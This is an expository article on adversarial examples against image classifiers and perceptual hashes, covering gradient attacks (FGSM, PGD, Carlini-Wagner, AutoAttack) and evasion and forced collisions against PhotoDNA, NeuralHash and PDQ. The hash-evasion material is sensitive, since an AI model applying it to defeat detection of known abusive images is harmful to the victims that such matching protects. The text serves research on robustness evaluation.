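# Adversarial robustness of image classifiers and perceptual hashes to small changes in the input

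## Classifiers, perceptual hashes and the measurement of small changes

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures, usually with a confidence score for each label. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure fits to labelled examples. Such a network can label ordinary photographs very accurately and still give a wrong label after a change that people barely notice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the best-known example. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added a faint pattern to the photograph's pixel values, it looked the same to a human viewer, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

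The added pattern is called a *perturbation*. The altered photograph is an *adversarial example*, an input with a small perturbation chosen to make a system give a wrong output. The choice of pattern matters because random noise of the same size often has essentially no effect, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out.

Perceptual hashes raise a similar concern. Online platforms compute these short codes from images to find copies of pictures they already know about, including illegal ones. Pictures that look nearly the same should have nearly the same hash. If a faint perturbation can change the hash a lot, the platform can miss a copy of a known picture. An attacker who can control how the hash changes can also make a harmless picture match a known one, so that the platform flags it by mistake.

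### Scores, loss and gradient

A digital image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. In the usual 8-bit format, each number runs from 0 to 255 (Farid, 2021, *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing*), so (255, 0, 0) is a pure bright red and (128, 128, 128) is a medium grey. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size GoogLeNet takes, is therefore a list $x$ of 150,528 numbers. A classifier is a function that turns $x$ into a list of scores, one for each possible label. A final step rescales the scores into confidences that add up to one, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest confidence.

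Training a network requires a loss, $J(\theta, x, y)$, which is a single number that measures how wrong the network is on an image $x$ with correct label $y$. Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the network's confidence in the correct label. For the original panda photograph, the loss is $-\ln 0.577$, or 0.55. After the perturbation, the network's confidence in "gibbon" is 99.3%, so its confidence in "panda" is at most 0.7% and the loss is at least 4.96.

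The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x J$, is a list as long as the image. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel value rises, with everything else fixed. For a small perturbation $\delta$ the new loss is approximately

$$J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i \delta_i \, (\nabla_x J)_i .$$

Training uses a different gradient, the one with respect to $\theta$, to change the network so that the loss on a fixed image falls. An attacker instead keeps the network fixed and changes the image so that the loss rises. Backpropagation computes both gradients efficiently, so anyone who has a copy of a network can also find out whether to increase or decrease each pixel's value. The panda's perturbation came from this information.

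### Norms and budgets

To say that a perturbation is small, one needs a measure of size. Two are standard. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any pixel value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$ (epsilon), is the largest perturbation that an experimenter allows the attacker, in a stated norm.

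A common budget is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. Researchers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so one step of the 8-bit scale becomes 1/255 and the budget is eight steps, about 3% of the range. Each of the three values in the grey pixel (128, 128, 128) may then change independently to anything from 120 to 136, and every pixel in the picture may change by up to eight steps at once. Altered values must also stay inside the range of the format, so a value of 3 can only fall to 0. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes attackers enforcing this limit by clipping.

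The two norms permit quite different changes. If all 150,528 values move by 8/255, the L-infinity norm is 0.031 and the L2 norm is about 12.2. If a single value instead changes from 0 to 255, both norms are 1. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 therefore allows a faint change everywhere but rules out one bright dot, whose norm is about thirty-two times the budget. An L2 budget of 1 allows the dot, but an attacker who spreads the change evenly over the image can move each value by less than one 8-bit step.

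An L2 figure means little without the size of the image, since the same faint change over more pixels has a larger norm. Any figure also depends on the scale of the pixel values. The panda's perturbation had an epsilon of 0.007, which corresponds to one step of an 8-bit image on the scale that GoogLeNet uses internally, but would be nearly two steps if pixel values ran from 0 to 1.

### What a norm misses

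A small norm is an imperfect proxy for "imperceptible". A change with a small enough norm is hard to see, but so are some changes with large norms. Brightening a whole photograph by sixteen steps is twice the 8/255 limit, yet most viewers would call the result the same photograph. Sliding the picture one pixel to the left can change values drastically along every sharp edge, and nobody notices. Visibility also depends on the background. A pattern eight steps strong is easier to see on a clear sky than on grass, though its norm is the same in both places.

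The acceptable size of a perturbation also depends on the images. Goodfellow and colleagues used an epsilon of 0.25, a quarter of the full pixel range, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They argued that each pixel in these images amounts to ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. A perturbation of that size is plainly visible, but the test is fair because the correct label stays obvious to a person. This is a weaker condition than invisibility, so it matters which of the two an experiment meets.

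Researchers who study hashes often report other measures alongside the norm. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, give L2 and L-infinity figures together with SSIM, a similarity index that compares the means, variances and covariance of pixel values and equals 1 for identical images. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), a study of protection for perceptual hashes, adds LPIPS and FID, which compare images through the internal features of a trained network. These measures are closer to human judgement in some respects, but LPIPS and FID rely on the kind of network whose robustness is under study. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noted that if a network assigns two indistinguishable images to different classes, the distance between its features cannot accurately reflect the difference people perceive.

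Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) argue in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* that existing metrics each capture only one aspect of similarity. They instead judge pairs of images directly, by whether colour, structure and content are preserved and whether any added noise leaves the picture looking the same. By these criteria, a slightly rotated, compressed or watermarked photograph still counts as the same photograph, regardless of the norm of the change.

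Norms have stayed in use because they are exact. Two laboratories can check that they allowed the same perturbations, and a proof can cover all of them. But the asymmetry in what norms measure also affects the results. A network that fails within a tiny L-infinity bound is certainly not robust to small changes, whereas a pass applies only to changes of that kind and size.

### Threat models

An attack budget defines what an attacker may change, while a full threat model also covers what the attacker wants and knows. In *CERTPHASH*, a study of hashes with provable guarantees, Yang, Liu and colleagues divide their threat model into knowledge, capabilities and objectives. Results from different experiments are comparable only when their threat models match on all three.

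In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the network's architecture and parameters, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows nothing about the network's internals and typically works by submitting images and observing the outputs. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) uses "gray box" for intermediate cases, in which the attacker has the training data or the network's raw scores. Other authors classify attacks that use scores as black-box because the attacker still has no access to the network's internals.

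An untargeted attack accepts any wrong output, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) expresses both in terms of the loss. The untargeted attacker raises the loss for the correct label $y$, and the targeted attacker lowers the loss for a chosen label $t$, both subject to $\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ for the altered image $x'$. The attack on the panda was untargeted. It raised the loss for "panda", and "gibbon" happened to be the label that became the top one.

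White-box tests, which give the attacker full knowledge of the system, are useful for measuring robustness because a system that withstands them does not depend on secrets that might leak. They can overstate the danger to a particular service, since real attackers may not have that knowledge, and black-box figures then matter more.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the missing attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Measured robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still labels correctly under every attack the experimenters tried within the budget.

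Ideally, experimenters would measure the share of test images for which *no* perturbation within the budget produces a wrong label. But nobody can check every perturbation. Even if each of the 150,528 values could only stay the same or move one step up or down, there would be $3^{150528}$ candidates for one image. Experimenters therefore search for perturbations, using gradients or other methods, and can miss one that produces a wrong label.

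Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value for a given test set. A correctly classified image with no adversarial example within the budget survives every attack, so it is always counted as robust. An image that does have an adversarial example may also be counted if the attacks are too weak to find one. For example, if a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and a first attack breaks 300 of those, its measured robust accuracy is 60%. If a second attack breaks 350, including 250 that the first had already broken, the figure falls to 50%, although the classifier has not changed. A third attack could leave the figure at 50% or lower it, even to zero, but could not raise it.

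When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples of handwritten digits, its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its measured accuracy was therefore 82.1% against a single attack, the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step along the sign of each gradient entry. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that this method is designed for speed, not for finding the smallest successful perturbation, and cites later work in which several smaller steps did better. The 82.1% is thus only an upper bound on the network's robustness. A lower bound requires a proof that covers all perturbations up to some size.

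### Exact fingerprints and perceptual ones

Hashes pose the same measurement problem with a different kind of output. A hash function computes a short code from a file, and a platform can compare the code of each upload with a list of codes from known files without storing those files. A single file can be uploaded many times. After a terrorist livestreamed the Christchurch mosque attacks in March 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video within 24 hours, according to Farid.

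Cryptographic hashes serve to recognise exact copies. They have what cryptographers call the avalanche effect: the smallest change to the file gives a code with no visible relation to the old one. Farid illustrates it with MD5, an old hash of this kind whose codes have 128 bits. The MD5 code of the text "An Overview of Perceptual Hashing" begins 7b2cc72c, and with a lower-case "a" at the start it begins 6df033f2. Two different pictures will almost never share such a code by accident, but changing a single pixel is enough to defeat the match. (MD5 no longer resists deliberate attack, though people still use it for simple matching.)

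A perceptual hash has the opposite aim of giving similar codes to images that look alike. Before explaining the real designs, Farid starts with a deliberately crude one, in which the code is the average red, green and blue values of the whole picture. A photograph of a welder gets (92, 88, 73) and one of a sunflower gets (155, 153, 17). The straight-line distance between those codes is about 106. A resized copy of the welder might get (91, 88, 73), which is a distance of 1 from the original. A system that calls two images copies whenever their codes are within, say, 5 of each other would accept the resized welder and reject the sunflower.

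That cut-off is the match threshold, the largest distance between two hashes at which a system treats the images as copies. Images $x_i$ and $x_j$ match when $D(H(x_i), H(x_j)) \le \tau$, where $H$ is the hash function, $D$ a distance and $\tau$ the threshold. A higher threshold catches more altered copies but also matches more pairs of unrelated images, and no setting eliminates both missed copies and false matches.

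A perceptual hashing system compares the overall look of images. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, explains in its *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) that two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may.

### Four hashes in outline

Most perceptual hashes follow the same stages. Preprocessing converts each image to a standard size and format. Later stages measure the image's features, turn them into a code, and compare that code with others. Four designs recur in the research.

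| Hash | Features | Code | Comparison | Neural network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pHash | Strength of slow light-dark waves across the image | 64 bits | Number of differing bits | No |
| PDQ | Also waves, in a separate design | 256 bits | Number of differing bits | No |
| PhotoDNA | Strength of edges in each block of the image | 144 numbers (1,152 bits) | Distance between the lists of numbers | No |
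| NeuralHash | 128 features from a trained network | 96 bits | Identical codes, or number of differing bits | Yes |

pHash is an open-source design. It turns the image grey, shrinks it and applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of waves of rising frequency. The slow waves carry the broad arrangement of light and dark and the fast ones carry fine detail. pHash keeps only slow waves, and each bit records whether one of them is stronger or weaker than the average. Two codes then differ by their Hamming distance, the number of positions at which the bits disagree.

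Facebook, now Meta, developed PDQ and open-sourced it in 2019. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) credits pHash as the inspiration and describes PDQ as a distinct algorithm built from the ground up. Besides its longer hash, PDQ outputs a quality score that flags images with little detail, such as large areas of one colour, because these are the most likely to match by accident.

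Microsoft and Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find known images of child sexual abuse, and it is still very widely used. In outline, it divides a grey version of the picture into blocks and measures the strength of the edges in each. Microsoft has never published the algorithm, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel could run it only as a black box, from leaked code. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) has since given the first mathematical description of a function whose outputs are identical to PhotoDNA's on a large database of test images.

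NeuralHash, which Apple announced in 2021 to check photographs on users' devices, replaces hand-made features with learned ones. Its network was trained on positive pairs, each made of an image and a cropped or rescaled copy, and negative pairs of different images, so that copies would have similar features. According to Struppek and colleagues, the 128 features place the image at a point in a 128-dimensional space divided by 96 hyperplanes, or flat surfaces. Each bit of the hash records which side of one hyperplane the point is on. Apple designed the system to give copies the same code. It withdrew the scanning plan after heavy criticism, but the hash function still ships in its devices.

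The realistic threat model for each hash depends on its history. Anyone can study PDQ in full. NeuralHash runs on the user's device, and researchers extracted it from there. PhotoDNA relied on secrecy that has since weakened. Ofcom observes that many published attacks need a copy of the hash function or knowledge of at least one entry on the list, so a service benefits from restricting access to both. It also observes that secrecy prevents outside researchers from finding accidental errors.

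### A hash with three bits

Suppose a simplified version of NeuralHash's last step takes three measured features of an image and outputs 1 for each positive feature and 0 for each negative one. A known picture with the features (0.02, −0.8, 0.5) then has the code 1, 0, 1.

Now someone perturbs the picture so that the first feature drops by 0.03. The features become (−0.01, −0.8, 0.5), which flips the first bit and makes the code 0, 0, 1. A system that requires identical codes no longer finds the copy, but one with a match threshold of one differing bit still does.

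The first bit was fragile because its feature was close to zero. The third would flip only if its feature fell by more than 0.5, and the second only if its feature rose by more than 0.8. To get past the one-bit threshold, an attacker must flip two bits. The pair that needs the smallest change is the first and third, and flipping both takes a change about twenty-five times as large as the one that was enough to defeat exact matching. A real attacker cannot adjust features one at a time, because each change to the pixels moves all of them, so the attacker must find a faint change that flips the right bits. If the features come from a neural network, the attacker can use gradients to find it, as with a classifier.

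*Evasion* means altering an image so that its hash no longer matches the original's. A *forced collision* means altering an image so that its hash matches that of a different-looking image. For example, if an unrelated picture has the features (−0.4, 0.3, 0.6), and so the code 0, 1, 1, an attacker who wants the exact code 1, 0, 1 must raise the first feature above zero, lower the second below zero and keep the third positive. A forced collision resembles a targeted attack on a classifier because it has to get particular bits right, while evasion is more like an untargeted attack, since the attacker can flip whichever bits change most easily.

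The looser threshold of one bit, which made evasion harder, makes it easier to force a collision in the second case. Lowering the second feature by a little over 0.3 gives 0, 0, 1, which differs from 1, 0, 1 in one place and counts as a match.

A collision can also happen without an attacker. If an unmodified third picture has the features (0.9, −0.1, 0.2), its code is 1, 0, 1, and the match is a *natural collision*. Three bits allow only eight codes, and under the one-bit threshold each code matches four of them, including itself. Ninety-six bits allow about $8 \times 10^{28}$ codes, but this makes natural collisions negligibly rare only if photographs are spread evenly over the codes, which has to be measured.

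A classifier can be scored against the correct label for each image, but a perceptual hash has no correct code for a picture. Yang and colleagues note that any value would do as long as the relations between codes are right. A hash therefore has no single clean accuracy. Measuring its performance on unaltered and innocently edited images takes two figures, the share of copies it misses and the share of unrelated pairs it matches, and both depend on the match threshold. Evasion and collision rates also depend on the threshold, so reporting either without it is as incomplete as reporting robust accuracy without the perturbation budget.

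## Attack experiments with full access to the classifier

An attacker with full access to a classifier can compute its gradient at any image and use it to search for an adversarial example by optimisation. Some researchers limit the size of the perturbation and look for any wrong label within that limit. Others look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Both approaches appeared in 2013, in papers from different fields.

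### The first attacks

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013, posted online in 2017) came to the problem from computer security, where people who send spam or malware edit it to get past filters. Their classifiers computed one number, $g(x)$, positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. The attack pushed $g(x)$ as low as it could while keeping the altered input within a maximum distance of the original. It did not stop just below zero, where the classifier would already make an error, because a defender could undo that by moving the threshold slightly. In each round the attack moved the input a short step in the direction in which $g$ falls fastest. If the step left the permitted region, the attack moved the input back to the region's edge.

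The first test used handwritten digits from MNIST and a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s. The attack could change an image by a total of 5,000 grey levels, about as much as turning twenty of its 784 pixels from black to white. The classifier reliably mistook the altered 3 for a 7, although the image looked only faintly like a 7. A second version rewarded the attack for staying close to real examples of the target class, and the result looked like a mixture of the two digits.

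Their main test used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files and detectors that counted keywords in each file's structure. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because removal might corrupt the file. With the detector set to a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, five to ten additions nearly always got a malicious file past a linear detector. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade, which Biggio and colleagues attributed to the search. Around most malicious files, the gradient of the network's $g$ was close to zero, so the attack stopped after a few steps. Adding the reward for resembling legitimate files gave the search a gradient to follow again and made evasion much more likely. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a later review, extends the method from two classes to many.

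Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, studied image classifiers and looked for the smallest change. Given an image $x$ with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a wrong label $t$, they wanted to

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta)=t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n ,$$

where $f$ is the label that the classifier outputs and $n$ the number of pixel values. Nobody knows how to solve this exactly for a large network in reasonable time. They instead minimised a sum of two terms, the size of the perturbation times a constant $c$, and the loss for the label $t$. They tried different values of $c$ and used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, for each. The perturbation that comes out is small, but a smaller one may exist.

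"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports adversarial examples that were hard to tell from the originals for every image tried on every network studied. The networks included small digit classifiers, AlexNet (a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs) and a network with about a billion parameters trained on images from YouTube. In the paper's AlexNet illustrations, every altered photograph was labelled "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 such images was 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, which is less than two steps on the 8-bit scale.

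Perturbations chosen to cause errors were far more effective than larger random noise. For one digit network, chosen perturbations with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in that network, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images. In a separate illustration, noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

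### One step along the gradient

The L-BFGS search needed many passes through the network for each image. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a formula that needs only one gradient. They started from the linear approximation of the loss $J$, in which adding a perturbation $\delta$ to the image $x$ changes the loss by about $\sum_i \delta_i \, g_i$, where $g$ is the gradient $\nabla_x J$.

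Under an L-infinity budget, each $\delta_i$ may take any value from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, independently of the others. Each term of the sum is therefore largest when $\delta_i$ has the full size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$. Doing this for every pixel value gives

$$\delta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),$$

and the predicted rise in the loss is $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. This is the fast gradient sign method, which produced the panda that GoogLeNet called a gibbon. (Under an L2 budget the same reasoning gives a perturbation proportional to the gradient itself, so pixels with larger gradients change more.)

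It may seem odd that such tiny changes add up to anything. Suppose a classifier has only two labels, "panda" and "gibbon", and computes the difference between their scores as a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 image. Let every weight be either 0.01 or −0.01. If the attacker moves each value by 1/255, always in the direction that lowers the sum, the total shift is

$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9 .$$

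If the signs are random instead, most of the changes cancel. The typical shift, measured by the standard deviation, is

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.015 .$$

The worst case is about 388 times the typical case, and 388 is the square root of the number of inputs.

A score difference of 4.6 corresponds to 99% confidence in "panda". The worst-case perturbation reduces the difference to −1.3 and the confidence to 21%, while the random one usually leaves the confidence at 99%. On a digit image with 784 values and weights of the same size, the worst-case shift would be only 0.03, or 28 times the random shift. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the general formula $\epsilon m n$ for the worst-case shift, where $\epsilon$ is the largest change to any one input, $m$ is the average size of the weights and $n$ is the number of inputs. The shift therefore grows with the number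 of inputs even when $\epsilon$ stays fixed. They also argued that this linearity explains adversarial examples in deep networks, but that claim is disputed.

For a linear classifier with two labels, the method finds the worst perturbation exactly. One such classifier, trained to tell 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% on unaltered digits and 99% on digits altered with an epsilon of 0.25. For a deep network the formula is only an approximation, but in 2014 it still led one network to mislabel 87.15% of altered images from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. The network's average confidence in the wrong labels was 96.6%. The epsilon was 0.1 on preprocessed pixel values, about a fifth of their standard deviation.

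Those scores come from early networks with no defenses. Researchers still run the method, mostly as a minimum test. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) say in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* that a model that fails this test cannot count as robust in any meaningful sense.

### Many steps within a budget

The gradient changes as the image moves, so the direction that was best at the original photograph may be a poor one halfway to the edge of the budget. An obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a collection of attack software, describes an early version called the basic iterative method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the approach standard under the name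 projected gradient descent. Each step is

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left( x^{k} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{k}, y)) \right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any image outside the budget to the nearest permitted one. For an L-infinity budget, the projection just clips each value.

Suppose a pixel has a value of 128, and the attack has a budget of eight levels on the 0–255 scale and a step size of two levels. The attack starts at a random point within the budget, such as 125. If the gradient for this pixel stays positive, the value rises to 127, 129, 131, 133 and 135. The next step would take it to 137, so the projection returns it to 136, the upper limit of the budget. If the gradient changes sign, the value reverses direction, which is impossible in a single-step attack. After a set number of steps, the experimenter can restart from another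 random point. The attack succeeds if any run ends in a wrong label.

Restarts matter because the loss has many local maxima, points from which every small move lowers it. To study these maxima, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, but their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima, so a network that withstood projected gradient descent would withstand all such attacks.

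They tested this on networks that had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples made against it during training. More search steadily lowered the measured robust accuracy:

| Attack | MNIST, epsilon 0.3 | CIFAR-10, epsilon 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Projected gradient descent, short run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
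| Projected gradient descent, longer run | 91.8% (100 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| 100 steps from each of 20 starting points | 89.3% | not reported |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy was more than ten percentage points lower under the twenty-step attack than under the one-step attack. The conjecture failed badly for other networks but held up rather well for these. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested them with a stronger set of attacks, and the figures fell only to 88.5% and 44.0%.

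### The smallest change that causes an error

Projected gradient descent searches for an error within a fixed perturbation budget, so a successful attack does not show whether half that budget would have been enough. Finding out requires an attack that minimises the perturbation, as Szegedy and colleagues had tried to do, preferably one faster than theirs.

The *DeepFool* attack (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses the exact formula for the distance to a straight boundary. In the two-label example above, the shortest route from "panda" to "gibbon" has an L2 length equal to the score difference divided by the L2 norm of the weights, which is $4.6 / 3.88 \approx 1.18$, or about 0.8 of an 8-bit step for each value.

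A real network has many labels and curved boundaries, so DeepFool treats it as linear near the current image and corrects itself as it goes. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) sets out the steps. For every wrong label $\ell$, the attack estimates the distance to the boundary with the original label $\ell_0$ as

$$\frac{|f_\ell(x_k) - f_{\ell_0}(x_k)|}{\|\nabla f_\ell(x_k) - \nabla f_{\ell_0}(x_k)\|_2} ,$$

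where $f_\ell$ now stands for the network's output for label $\ell$. It picks the label with the smallest estimate, moves the image by that distance straight towards the estimated boundary, and checks the network's label. If the label has not changed, it repeats the calculation from the new point.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues presented this attack as a way to quantify robustness reliably. But the attack stops at the first boundary it crosses, and a nearer one may lie in another direction, so the distance it returns is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest boundary.

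Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to the two-term sum of Szegedy and colleagues and changed the second term. Let $z_i$ be the network's score for label $i$ before the step that turns scores into confidences. In its untargeted L2 form, the attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Bigl( z_y(x+\delta) - \max_{i \neq y} z_i(x+\delta),\ 0 \Bigr).$$

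The second term is how far the score of the correct label $y$ exceeds the highest score among the other labels. It reaches zero when the two scores are equal, and changing the image beyond that point doesn't reduce it further.

The constant $c$ sets the trade-off between distortion and success. In the two-label example, with $c = 0.3$, the sum is smallest at a perturbation of L2 norm 0.58. This perturbation lowers the score difference only from 4.6 to 2.3, and the classifier still labels the image "panda" with 91% confidence. Once $c$ reaches about 0.61, the second term is large enough that minimizing the sum moves the image to the boundary, at a norm of 1.18. On a deep network nobody knows the right value in advance, so the attack raises $c$ after a failure, lowers it after a success, and keeps the smallest successful perturbation. An experimenter can also require the wrong label's score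 to lead by a set margin, which takes more distortion but gives an adversarial example further from the boundary.

Khan and colleagues report that the attack succeeded on every image they tried, including on networks with a defence that had supposedly cut the success rate to 0.5%. The attack is slower than projected gradient descent, and many experimenters now use only the second term of its objective. Mądry and colleagues did this with a 30-step search on their CIFAR-10 network and measured 46.8% accuracy, close to the 45.8% they measured with the ordinary loss.

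| Attack | What the experimenter fixes | What the attack looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | Budget | A wrong label, in one step |
| Projected gradient descent | Budget | A wrong label, in many steps and from several starts |
| L-BFGS search | Wrong label | The smallest change that produces it |
| DeepFool | Norm | The smallest change that produces any wrong label |
| Carlini-Wagner | Norm, and optionally a wrong label or a lead | The smallest change that meets the demand |

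A minimum-norm attack (the last three rows) gives more information per run than a fixed-budget attack, because an error found at a distance of 0.02 counts for every budget of 0.02 or above. An experimenter can therefore plot robust accuracy against budget from one distance per image. Fixed-budget attacks do not have to shrink the perturbation, which makes them efficient when only one budget is of interest.

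### When a search finds nothing

A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, since anyone can run the altered image through the network and check both the label and the size of the perturbation. If an attack fails, there may still be an adversarial example within the perturbation limit that the search missed.

Even a thorough search can miss adversarial examples. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) examines four CIFAR-10 images on which untargeted projected gradient descent had failed after 200 steps from each of 20 starting points. An attack that targeted each wrong label in turn succeeded on all four. The loss around the images was smooth and the gradients had no visible defect, but over much of the permitted region they led the untargeted search to the wrong side.

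More often the problem is the loss. The gradient of the usual loss shrinks along with the confidence left for the wrong labels. If a network with three labels gives scores of 10, 7 and 4, its confidence in the first label is 95%, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all scores by 100 doesn't change any image's label, but it reduces the confidence left for the other labels to around $10^{-130}$, which the arithmetic that most networks use rounds to zero. The gradient then becomes zero too, and an attack that follows it makes no progress.

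Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network that behaved almost exactly like this. Its clean accuracy was 81.3%, and a strong gradient attack on the usual loss only reduced it to 79.7%. Dividing the network's scores by a constant, which does not change any predicted label, made projected gradient descent effective. Their full set of attacks reduced accuracy to 40.2%. The neural networks in the 2013 PDF experiment had appeared secure because of the same kind of flatness.

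The step size is another weak point in these experiments. Croce and Hein observed that the loss usually levels off after a few steps of projected gradient descent, at a value that depends heavily on the step size. An attack run for 1,000 steps is therefore not necessarily stronger than one run for 50.

### AutoAttack

By 2020 many published defences had failed when other people attacked them. Their inventors had usually tested them with a single attack, whose settings they chose themselves. Croce and Hein found poor evaluations even in papers that tried to follow guidelines for testing defences properly. To remove the need for tuning, they built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with all settings fixed in advance.

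Two of the four attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step size. They begin with steps of twice the budget to move the image quickly across the permitted region. At set checkpoints, each attack halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then resumes from the best point it has found.

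The first version uses the ordinary loss and the second a new one, the difference of logits ratio:

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} ,$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 10, 7 and 4 with the first label correct, this is $-3/6$, or −0.5. For scores of 1,000, 700 and 400 it is still −0.5, so inflating the scores no longer hides the gradient. AutoAttack runs a targeted form of this attack against the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.

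The third part is the Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). FAB is a minimum-norm method related to DeepFool. It also approximates the boundary as flat, but after crossing the boundary it steps back towards the original image to look for a smaller perturbation. The fourth part is Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's output scores and so does not depend on gradients.

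An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the attacks on 49 networks from recent papers on defences and measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one network, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. For the exception, the original paper reported an accuracy 0.03 points lower, using a search with 180 restarts that required far more computation.

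None of the four attacks would have been enough alone. The version with the ordinary loss was up to 89 percentage points worse than the best attack on the same network, Square Attack up to 70 and FAB up to 59. The version with the new loss was the most dependable, never more than 12 points behind the best. On one CIFAR-10 network, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack left 20.4% of the images correctly labelled. The four together left 18.5%, because the other attacks caused errors on some images where Square Attack had failed.

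AutoAttack became the standard test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to rank defended networks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) drew on RobustBench, which then covered more than 120 of these networks, to study automatically assembled combinations of attacks. The leaderboard also gives the best-known robust accuracy next to each AutoAttack result. This is sensible because Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test that any new defence should pass and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

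### Comparing attacks by the distances they find

AutoAttack yields one number for one perturbation budget, and that number doesn't show how much more a better search would have found. AttackBench (2025), a benchmark for the attacks themselves, addresses this second limitation. According to *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), it runs a large pool of attacks on the same network with the same number of queries (forward or backward passes through the network) and keeps the smallest perturbation that any of them found for each image. The resulting curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget is called the "attack frontier". Each attack's score, its Attack Optimality Index, depends on how close its own curve comes to the frontier.

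Suppose a network labels three images correctly. Attack A makes it mislabel them at distances of 2, 4 and 5 (in 8-bit steps), and attack B does so at 3, 3 and 5. The frontier uses the smaller distance for each image, which gives 2, 3 and 5. The area under a curve is the average distance, so it is 3.67 for each attack and 3.33 for the frontier. The frontier reaches zero accuracy at a budget of 5, and the index divides the attack's distance below 5 by the frontier's. This gives $(5-3.67)/(5-3.33)$, or 80%, for each attack. Using both attacks together gives 100%.

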